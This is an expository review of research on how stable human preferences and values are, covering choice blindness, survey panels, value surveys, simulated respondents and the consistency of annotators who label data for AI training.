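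### Can a choice change what people want?

People may come to like something more if they believe they chose it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by asking people to rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, which looks as if choosing changed the preference.

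Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that people with fixed preferences would produce the same result if each rating contained random error. Suppose a woman has always liked one painting slightly more than another, but happened to rate them equally the first time. She will probably choose the one she prefers, and will probably rate it higher the second time. Chen and Risen showed this by having people choose only after both sets of ratings. The gap between the item people later chose and the one they rejected still widened from the first ratings to the second, before anyone had chosen.

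Swapping the chosen item for the rejected one avoids this problem, because the experimenter controls what people think they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between pairs of faces, explained their choices and then chose again from the same pairs. They picked the same face again in 93% of the pairs that had not been swapped, so their preferences were quite stable when nobody interfered. In swapped pairs, they picked their original choice only 57% of the time. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

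The more reliable comparison is between 93% and 57%, because the researchers chose at random which pairs to swap. People probably missed more swaps when their preference was already weak, which could explain part of the difference between noticed and unnoticed swaps.

Such changes may not last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also found that swapping faces changed people's preferences in the short term, but the effect had gone a week later. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found longer-lasting changes in two experiments. Swedish students rated policies on a tablet, which moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. The students corrected about half of the altered answers, but their attitudes had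 still shifted towards the false answers a week later. This shift was considerably larger among students who had to explain the answers than among those who only confirmed them.

The evidence on voting is mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues such as fuel tax during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, so that their overall score favoured the other side. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were then willing to consider switching between the left and right coalitions, but this figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10% moved all the way from one side to the other, and nobody checked whether the change lasted until election day. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*,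 Rieznik and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration, so some trace of their original views seems to have remained.

An AI system that tells people what they prefer could therefore create preferences it had wrongly attributed to them. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that he likes blunt criticism and asks him why, he may give a reason and then choose blunter replies. Those choices would seem to confirm the assistant's guess.

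### Constructed or discovered?

In 1995 Paul Slovic, who had run the betting experiments with Lichtenstein, drew much of this research together to argue that people often have no ready-made preference when they face a difficult or unfamiliar decision. They construct one while answering, from whatever the question and setting bring to mind, so different questions produce different preferences. Zaller and Feldman's theory is a similar account of political opinions.

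The thesis is easy to overstate, because people in these experiments seem to have arrived with stable likes and dislikes and improvised mainly when they had to trade one thing off against another, such as a better chance of winning against a larger prize. All 86 students preferred the better combination of gambles once they could see it, and nearly all the business students preferred the better wine. If this interpretation is right, a learner can expect steady answers about whether people want a reply to be accurate and kind, but less steady ones about how much accuracy they would give up for kindness.

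Plott, who had tried to explain the reversals away, proposed a rival account in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He held that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. He expected first answers to an unfamiliar question to be impulsive and easily swayed, and the anomalies to fade as people gain experience. Neither the Swedish experiments with faces and policies nor the disease problem gave people such practice.

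Experiments on preference reversals provide some support for Plott. Collins and James write that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as they would be if people had stable preferences and made random mistakes.

But people's answers may settle down with practice because they have constructed a preference and stuck to it, rather than discovered one. People who start in different places should end up in the same place if they are discovering a preference, but in different places if they are constructing one. Ariely and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this test. They played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone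 then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise, in nine rounds with real payments. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and experience did not reduce the effect of the starting price. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, so each group's answers made sense on their own.

The result would be strong evidence against Plott's view if it were reliable, but Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. It is also unclear whether markets reveal people's preferences. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had just seen. These bidders will become more consistent with one another, but they may be learning the market price rather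 than their own preferences.

Plott's hypothesis is most plausible where experience can correct a mistake. Someone who overpays for long shots will lose money, and someone who buys a bad wine will find out when they drink it. Nobody can experience both outcomes of the disease problem, and annotators usually get no feedback either. Even if people have stable preferences about such cases, practice may not reveal them.

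Framing effects can also weaken without any feedback. In experiments the political scientist James Druckman published in 2004, people who read only one version of a problem showed the usual effects. The effects largely disappeared when people also read the competing version or discussed the problem with others who had read it. Druckman concluded that framing matters less in politics than laboratory studies suggest, because rival parties usually describe the same policy in opposing ways. Paul Miller and N. S. Fagley found in 1991 that asking people to give reasons for their choice also removed the effect.

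Thinking harder does not reliably stop wording from swaying people's choices. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that people who enjoy thinking were as easily swayed as others when they saw only one version of a problem. They were more consistent when they saw both, perhaps because they noticed that the versions were equivalent and wanted their answers to match. If so, their second answer may depend on which version they read first. Showing annotators both versions could stop a single wording from deciding the result, but a learner would need to vary the order before treating matching answers as a preference the annotators already had.

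## Are broad values steadier, and can surveys measure them for AI?

A woman who changes her mind about a trade agreement may still care about fairness all her life. If people's broad values last longer than their opinions on particular issues, a developer could teach an AI system those values and have it work out specific cases from them.

Much of the research on broad values uses a set of ten, including benevolence, power, security and self-direction, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged in a circle. Values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict, so people who care a lot about security usually care less about excitement. In some questionnaires, respondents rate how important each value is as a guiding principle. In others, they read a description of an imaginary person and rate how much they resemble that person.

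### Twelve years of values

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, measured nine of these values seven times between 2008 and 2020 in 1,599 Dutch people. Correlations between consecutive rounds, one to three years apart, averaged 0.53. That is only slightly higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 for policy questions in Converse's panel, and well below the correlations for party identification.

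The correlation hardly fell with time, however, and was still 0.44 between the first round and the last. If people's values had really drifted enough to produce a correlation of 0.53 at each step, six steps would have reduced it to about 0.02. The reasoning behind Heise's formula gives a rough estimate of the real drift. Let R be the reliability of the measure and s the correlation between people's true values in one round and the next. Then

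R × s = 0.53 and R × s⁶ = 0.44

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s⁵ = 0.83, so s is about 0.96 and R about 0.55. Over the 12 years, people's true values would correlate at about 0.8 (0.96⁶). This calculation assumes equal gaps between rounds and constant noise, but it suggests that most changes in people's answers were temporary. As with Converse's data, we can't tell from a reliability of 0.55 whether the questions are vague or many people have no firm priorities.

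Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. Even the average makes people's rankings look more stable than they are, because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so the rankings of two strangers would also be correlated. Millennials, the youngest group, had the least stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.48.

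Values seem to settle with age in Germany too. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports on a panel whose members were 21 on average in 1990. Correlations between early rounds were about 0.5, and by the last round they had risen to between 0.64 and 0.72 for three of four broad groups of values. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two rounds of a survey. Both studies combined the values into four broad groups, which removes some noise, so their figures can't be compared directly with the Dutch ones.

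### Moral judgments, risk and patience

Steady values would be most useful to a developer if they led to steady judgments about particular cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names for the second round to make the stories harder to recognise.

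The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66. People changed 49% of their ratings, though often by only a point or two, and 14% of ratings moved to the opposite side of the scale. The share that switched sides ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one about gas.

Correlations can be a misleading measure of how stable people's ratings are. The transplant dilemma had a lower correlation than the footbridge dilemma (0.61 against 0.72), but fewer people changed their rating of it (30% against 48%). Most people probably reject killing a patient for their organs, and when people's ratings hardly differ, even small changes can lower the correlation a lot.

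Answers to general moral statements were not clearly steadier than answers to dilemmas, even though dilemmas set one moral concern against another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their results with retests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about broad concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty. One research team had found test-retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82, and another had found 0.46 to 0.75.

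Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if values guided moral judgment in a stable way, people should at least judge the same case the same way twice. But someone can be firmly against killing and firmly in favour of saving more lives, and still waver when she has to choose between them. Her values would be stable, but knowing them would not tell a developer how she wants the dilemma resolved. The developer would also need to know how she weighs one value against the other, and people seem to improvise most when weighing values.

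Economists have often treated people's willingness to take risks and to wait as fixed traits. In a 2017 study, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some of the participants after six months. People's descriptions of themselves as cautious or daring were considerably steadier than their behaviour in gambling tasks, and their results on one task hardly matched their results on another. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger studied patience in about 1,400 people over two years, using real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The overall pattern of choices did not change, but some individuals' choices did, and changes in income, employment or family did not explain why.

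### Do people update or return to a baseline?

The General Social Survey, the source of the earlier evidence on "welfare", interviewed three groups of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, used these interviews to estimate the reliability of 293 questions. They conclude that most did well, but only 133 (45%) scored above 0.70, a conventional threshold for adequate reliability. Questions about facts were generally more reliable than questions about opinions.

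Reliability alone doesn't reveal what happens when people change their answers. A woman who begins to support legal abortion may have changed her mind for good, or she may go back to her old answer in two years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, devised a test to separate these possibilities. They start from two models of a person's answer, y, at interview t:

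Active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here v(t) is whatever moves the answer on that occasion, such as a news story or a misreading of the question. In the first model, each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. In the second, the person tends to return to a fixed baseline, U.

The models make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, their second answer is the best guide to the third, and the first adds nothing. If they return to a baseline, the first and second answers are equally good guides, because each is the baseline plus some passing influence. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

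expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

The number β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and is 0 if people answer at random. The number φ is the second answer's share of the predictive weight. It is 0.5 if people return to a baseline and moves towards 1 if they update. The researchers fit the equation twice for each question, once with φ fixed at 0.5 and once with φ free, and compare the fits using a statistic that penalises the free version for its extra flexibility. If the fixed version scores at least as well, they conclude there is no evidence of updating.

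Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether abortion should be legal after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 were fluctuating around a baseline, their third answer would be equally likely to match the first or the second, so about 129 should have kept their new answer, but 147 did. From the difference, the researchers conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had changed their minds in a lasting way.

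That estimate is probably about half the true number, because the expected 129 already includes half of the people who had really changed. If n people changed for good and half of the others kept their new answer by chance, then n + (257 − n)/2 = 147, so n is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The conclusion still holds, since the other 220 people who changed their answers seem to have been wavering.

The pattern was similar for most of the 183 questions and scales they tested. About 40% of them (75) showed no evidence of updating, and for most of the others φ was not far above 0.5. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a second method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence for settled dispositions.

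For a learner, this means an answer from four years ago is usually about as informative as one from two years ago, and averaging them is better than keeping only the latest. But someone can have a settled disposition in this sense without having an opinion. A person who flips a coin at every interview also has a fixed baseline, at 50-50, and her answers never show lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey accept this, and use β to judge how consistent the answers are. Views on abortion were quite consistent, but views on particular kinds of government spending were not.

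What a survey question refers to can change while its wording stays the same. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of all. φ was 0.95 in the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews, but 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's presidency. A lifelong Democrat could have lost or gained confidence in the executive without changing any of her political views, so a learner that had stored "trusts the executive" as one of her values would have been wrong after the next election.

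The test can also miss real change. If everyone's views move in the same direction by the same amount, the change appears in α and does not affect φ. Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, which hides some real updating. Four years may also be too short to see how marriage, children or retirement affect people's views. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, makes this objection using six long-running panels, and argues for a model in which early experience has lasting effects but later transitions can still change people.

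### What steady attitudes have in common

People are steadier about what matters to them. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) measured 20 values in 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The more important a value was, the more stable it tended to be. Personality traits showed no such pattern. Krosnick found in the 1980s that policy attitudes people called important also changed less. But people can still give unsteady answers about an issue they care about if they have mixed feelings about it.

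Experience also seems to make views steadier. On several questions in Kiley and Vaisey's study, including whether most people can be trusted, all evidence of lasting change disappeared after the age of 30. On a few others, older people were more likely than younger ones to change their minds. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because few 25-year-olds have had to think about it.

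Attachment to a familiar group can also keep people's answers steady, as Converse found for party identification and for policies on the treatment of Black Americans. Kiley and Vaisey found the same for party affiliation, though people who did switch tended to stay with their new party. They suggest that joining a party or a church gives a person friends and routines that maintain the change, while a private shift from moderate to conservative has no such support.

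Even questions about familiar groups can get unreliable answers. Hout and Hastings found 15 questions with reliabilities below 0.40, and most were about racial stereotypes or about racial and gender discrimination. Someone may know exactly whether she wants her children to attend an integrated school but have no fixed idea of how to rate a whole race on a numbered scale of how hard-working its members are.

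### Steady totals, unsteady people

Surveys of values usually report averages for whole countries, and these can be steady even when individuals' answers are not. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 200 firmly support a policy, 100 firmly oppose it, and 700 have no opinion and answer by flipping a coin. If researchers survey the group twice, about 550 people will express support each time. About 350 people will change their answers, but roughly as many will switch in one direction as in the other, so total support will usually stay within three percentage points of 55%.

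Political scientists have used this cancelling to defend public opinion as a whole against Converse's findings about individuals. In the example, people with opinions favour the policy by two to one. The coin-flippers make that majority look smaller, but they don't change which side wins.

That defence fails if people without opinions lean the same way. Suppose only 100 people firmly support the policy, 200 firmly oppose it, and the 700 without an opinion each have a 70% chance of agreeing because the question is phrased as a statement. The survey will show about 59% support, although people with opinions oppose the policy by two to one. This majority would be just as steady from year to year. Something similar may have happened in Cobb and Nance's survey on trade agreements, when neutral people had to pick a side.

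### What the World Values Survey asks

AI researchers often use the World Values Survey to measure national values. It began in 1981 and has covered more than 100 countries. The round that ran from 2017 to 2022 had almost 300 questions, including how important God is in the respondent's life, which qualities children should learn at home, and whether abortion, divorce or cheating on taxes can ever be justified. Because interviewers normally question a new sample of people in each round, the survey can track a country's averages over decades, but it can't show whether the same person would give the same answer next month.

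Many of its questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, so the habit of agreeing affects the results. This can distort comparisons between countries, because the habit is more common in some than in others. Hester van Herk, Ype Poortinga and Theo Verhallen found in 2004 that people in Greece, Italy and Spain were more inclined to agree, and to choose the ends of a scale, than people in Britain, France and Germany. A Greek average can therefore be higher than a German one even if the two publics feel the same.

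People also give answers that make them look good. In 1993 Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared what Americans told pollsters about going to church with counts of people at services, and concluded that actual attendance was about half what the polls implied. People in the General Social Survey report their church attendance consistently, so asking them again would not expose the exaggeration.

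### When "most people" means different people

To compare countries, researchers need measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in each of them. They usually test for it with a model of each answer:

answer = a + b × value + error

The value is what the researchers want to measure, b is how strongly the answer depends on it, and a is the answer's starting level. To compare how the value relates to other things, such as income, b must be the same in both countries. To compare the countries' averages, a must also be the same. Suppose the average value is 6 and b is 1 in both countries, but people in the second tend to agree more, so a is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The average answers will be 6 and 7, and a researcher who assumes invariance will report a difference in values that doesn't exist.

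The survey's question about trust is a well-documented failure. It asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. In a 2011 analysis of 51 countries, Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel used separate questions about trust in family, neighbours and strangers to work out whom respondents meant by "most people". In 41 of the countries, respondents mainly meant people outside their own circle. But those in China and other countries with a Confucian tradition had a much narrower group in mind than those in wealthy Western countries, and some countries' positions in the trust ranking changed dramatically once the researchers allowed for this. A Chinese and a Swedish respondent who both say that most people can be trusted may therefore have different attitudes to strangers.

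Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the survey's best-known value scales in 2016 and found them comparable only among a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had developed those scales, replied that a country's average can be meaningful even if the questions fit together differently there, as long as the average predicts what it should, such as how democratic the country is. This defence is reasonable for research on whole countries, but it is less help to a developer who wants a chatbot to respond well to an individual user.

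### From value surveys to AI models

In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic turned surveys of this kind into a test for language models. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. The researchers gave a model each question, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, and compared that with the share of people in each country who had chosen it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, the model gave answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the model's answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

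The human data in this comparison are one set of percentages per country, from people who each answered once, so the score cannot distinguish disagreement between people from instability in each person's answers. A model that scores well also reproduces any tendency to agree with statements and any differences in how people understood the question.

Later work found problems with the models' answers. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell varied how they presented survey questions to leading models. Small changes in format could change which culture a model appeared to resemble, and a model that resembled a culture on some issues did not reliably resemble it on others. The human answers used for comparison still came from a single wording of each question.

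Developers can also train models on survey results, as Joseph Suh and colleagues did in 2025 with 3,362 questions from American surveys and the answers of many social groups. Training reduced the gap between the models' predictions and the real percentages by up to 46%, including on questions the models had not seen. This is useful for predicting polls. But the models were again trained on how each group had answered on one occasion, so better predictions are not evidence that they have learned what people would want if asked differently.

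### Asking the public about the rules

Some developers have asked the public about AI directly, instead of using people's views on topics such as divorce to infer how they want a chatbot to behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

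The organisers turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained a model on them. About half of their content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The new model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

The published accounts of this project, Collective Constitutional AI, describe one round of voting and no retest. Its format was also the most vulnerable to the habit of agreeing, since people may vote for a statement that sounds decent without ever having thought about it. The organisers removed duplicates from the list, which made voting less tedious. But leaving in a few pairs of statements with the same or opposite meanings would have given them an easy way to check how much the wording mattered.

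Participants in OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project did a more concrete task, ranking actual responses to prompts. OpenAI has not reported how often the same participant ranked the same responses differently on another day or under different instructions. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret the 80% agreement between participants and the model that applied OpenAI's rules. Suppose participants were as unsteady as the people in Jenke and King's surveys, who changed 23% of their choices between two candidates within minutes. A model that always picked each person's favoured option would then match their choices only about 87% of the time, and 80% would be close to the best possible score. If participants were perfectly steady, the 80% would mean the rules conflicted with a fifth of what they wanted.

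The missing retest matters most for the disagreements, because OpenAI used them to decide which rules to reconsider. Averaging over participants would not remove any effect of the instructions, since everyone received them.

### Simulated respondents

Simulated respondents appear to let researchers avoid the cost of surveying people again. A researcher gives a language model a profile of a person and asks it to answer as that person would. The researcher can repeat this thousands of times, with any wording of the questions. Researchers call a simulation of a particular individual a digital twin.

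The most careful early test surveyed people twice. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. The simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey about 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The researchers therefore described the simulations as 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

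Other tests of individual twins have gone worse. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with twins built from their earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The correlation between a person's new answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins captured some differences between people but predicted a given person's judgments poorly.

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, published a test of whether digital twins could replace people in opinion polls. Aaron Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the twins also exaggerated the differences between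 groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A developer who relied on such a poll could conclude that a real minority view did not exist. Pew has decided not to use AI to simulate public opinion, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

The polling firm Verasight reached a similar conclusion, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to doubt simulated ones. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within about two percentage points of a real poll on President Trump's approval rating but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Models may do well on familiar questions because their training data contain many earlier polls on them. If so, they are least reliable on the questions for which a developer has no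 human answers.

Elections let researchers check simulated polls against actual votes rather than other surveys. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls on the same day in 14 Senate races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points. The averages of real polls were more accurate but still missed it by 6.4 points.

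*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assuming that every group gave the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Human inconsistency is a fair excuse when a simulation fails to match one person's answer, because that person might answer differently if asked again, but it is a much weaker excuse for errors about whole groups, where most of the random variation cancels out.

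## How stable are the judgments collected to train AI?

Repeated questions are rare in the data used to train or rank AI models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from the public site Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, more than 99.9% of the combinations of prompt and model pair had only one vote.

A few recent studies have collected the same judgments twice from the same people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

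The second figure is somewhat further from chance than it looks, because people could also answer "about the same". They did so in 18% of the study's judgments, and moving to that answer counted as a change. Someone answering at random with that share of ties would prefer the same reply again only about 41% of the time. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, since it rests on 46 and 29 comparisons. Still, about a third of people's preferences did not last three days, even though they were judging replies to their own questions about their own lives and had good reason to have a preference.

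### Disagreement between people

Researchers publish agreement rates much more often. These measure how often two people give the same label, and they vary widely between tasks. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by Anthropic, annotators picked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Wu reports that Anthropic researchers agreed with these annotators about 63% of the time, and that Wu's own 50 participants agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. By contrast, three experts who applied set criteria to records of AI systems' reasoning for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time.

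Low agreement doesn't prove that anyone is wavering. Recall the two groups that each gave response A about 75% of their votes, one divided between firm supporters of A and B and the other made up of people who all leaned weakly towards A. Two people picked at random will disagree about 38% of the time in either group, although only the second group wavers. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, and each answer is independent of the last, then

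disagreement between people = instability within people + 2 × (variance of p across people)

In the first group, p is 1 for some people and 0 for others. Its variance is 0.1875, and twice that is 0.375, which equals the entire disagreement rate. In the second group, p is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero and all of the disagreement comes from instability.

Since a variance can't be negative, people on average contradict themselves no more often than they contradict one another. High agreement between people is therefore good evidence that their judgments are stable. The three experts, for example, would probably repeat their own labels at least 92.6% of the time. Low agreement is much less informative. If any two annotators disagreed 37% of the time, they could contradict themselves anywhere from 0% to 37% of the time on average, and only asking them again would narrow that range.

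### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases where someone happened to have been asked the same question twice. The first was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The second was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

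Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. In one pair, both prompts asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second asked for much more graphic cruelty. About 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction the researchers expected, so these annotators had noticed a real difference between the prompts.

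The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix reports that 54.9% of a much larger set of 43,933 similar pairs are inconsistent under the same 15-point rule. Many of these pairs are probably different responses to the same prompt, which people had good reason to score differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure may come from the larger set too, since it is so close to 54.9%.

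The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. The rate was 5.0% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24.2% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

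Averaging across raters would fix only some of this. The two software prompts had almost the same average rating (48.2 and 49.3), so the individual differences largely cancelled out. But the reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and a larger panel would probably have reproduced that gap. Perhaps the first prompt's reference to ignoring alarms sounded more reckless. If so, the two prompts were not fully equivalent. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree.

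Careless reading could also produce large gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with the content and persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which carelessness alone would not explain. In their own small survey, two of 15 participants (about 13%) rated equivalent prompts at least 15 points apart.

### Four kinds of answer

To explain inconsistencies in annotators' answers, Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers into four kinds and recommend handling each differently. They applied this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt.

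| Kind of answer | Example from PRISM | Cases | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude: the annotator has no preference | A correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, rated 89 and 15 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator improvises one | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the elicitation and interpret with caution |
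| Measurement artefact: the task or a lapse distorts the answer | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: a real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The 25 nonattitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but the researchers picked these cases because the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They acknowledge that this selection prevents any estimate of how common nonattitudes are in general. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs, but that isn't a reliable estimate either, because people without an opinion can give the same score twice.

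The researchers also based the classification partly on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so they counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other pleasantries as nonattitudes. Only four cases involved ethical or political values, and they counted none of those as nonattitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that missing preferences are a particular danger for value judgments, but the nonattitudes found here are mostly erratic scores for small talk.

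Some of the 44 may not be repeated ratings. After the opening exchange of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two responses from the same model side by side and rated both, and for a short message the model could easily produce the same text twice. In one case, two identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" scored 100 and 50. The user must have written that message after the opening exchange, so if the replies were on the screen together, the annotator may have moved one slider and ignored the other. Four of the nine examples that the paper prints, including the greeting rated 10, 50 and 100, contain a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. PRISM's records identify the turn each rating came from, so researchers could check whether identical replies were shown together.

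### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases judgments about harm. They scored each PluriHarms annotator's inconsistency and split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the paper reports that removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If less consistent annotators really are more permissive, a model trained on everyone's judgments equally may be too permissive.

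The inconsistency score divides how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by how much they vary across random sets of prompts that person rated. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt, because PluriHarms has none. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts on a theme can therefore look inconsistent.

The scale's upper limit could create the link between strictness and consistency. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five everyday prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five prompts about violence 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict annotator sees the same differences between prompts but rates each one 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100, so her ratings for violence are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The inconsistency score for violence is about 0.27 for the lenient annotator and 0.12 for the strict one. Each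 would repeat their own ratings exactly next week, but the strict annotator looks more than twice as consistent because the scale stops at 100.

Among the real annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. A ceiling effect may explain some or most of it, and only repeated ratings could show how much. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators who called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn from only the more consistent half of annotators instead of everyone, and for 11 when they were drawn from only the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Without repeated ratings, the changes are hard to interpret, because the more consistent half was also the stricter half, so borderline verdicts would have flipped even if every annotator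 had been perfectly steady.

Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent judgments by recruiting different people. Annotators' age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency scores, and the scores differed more between themes than between annotators.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

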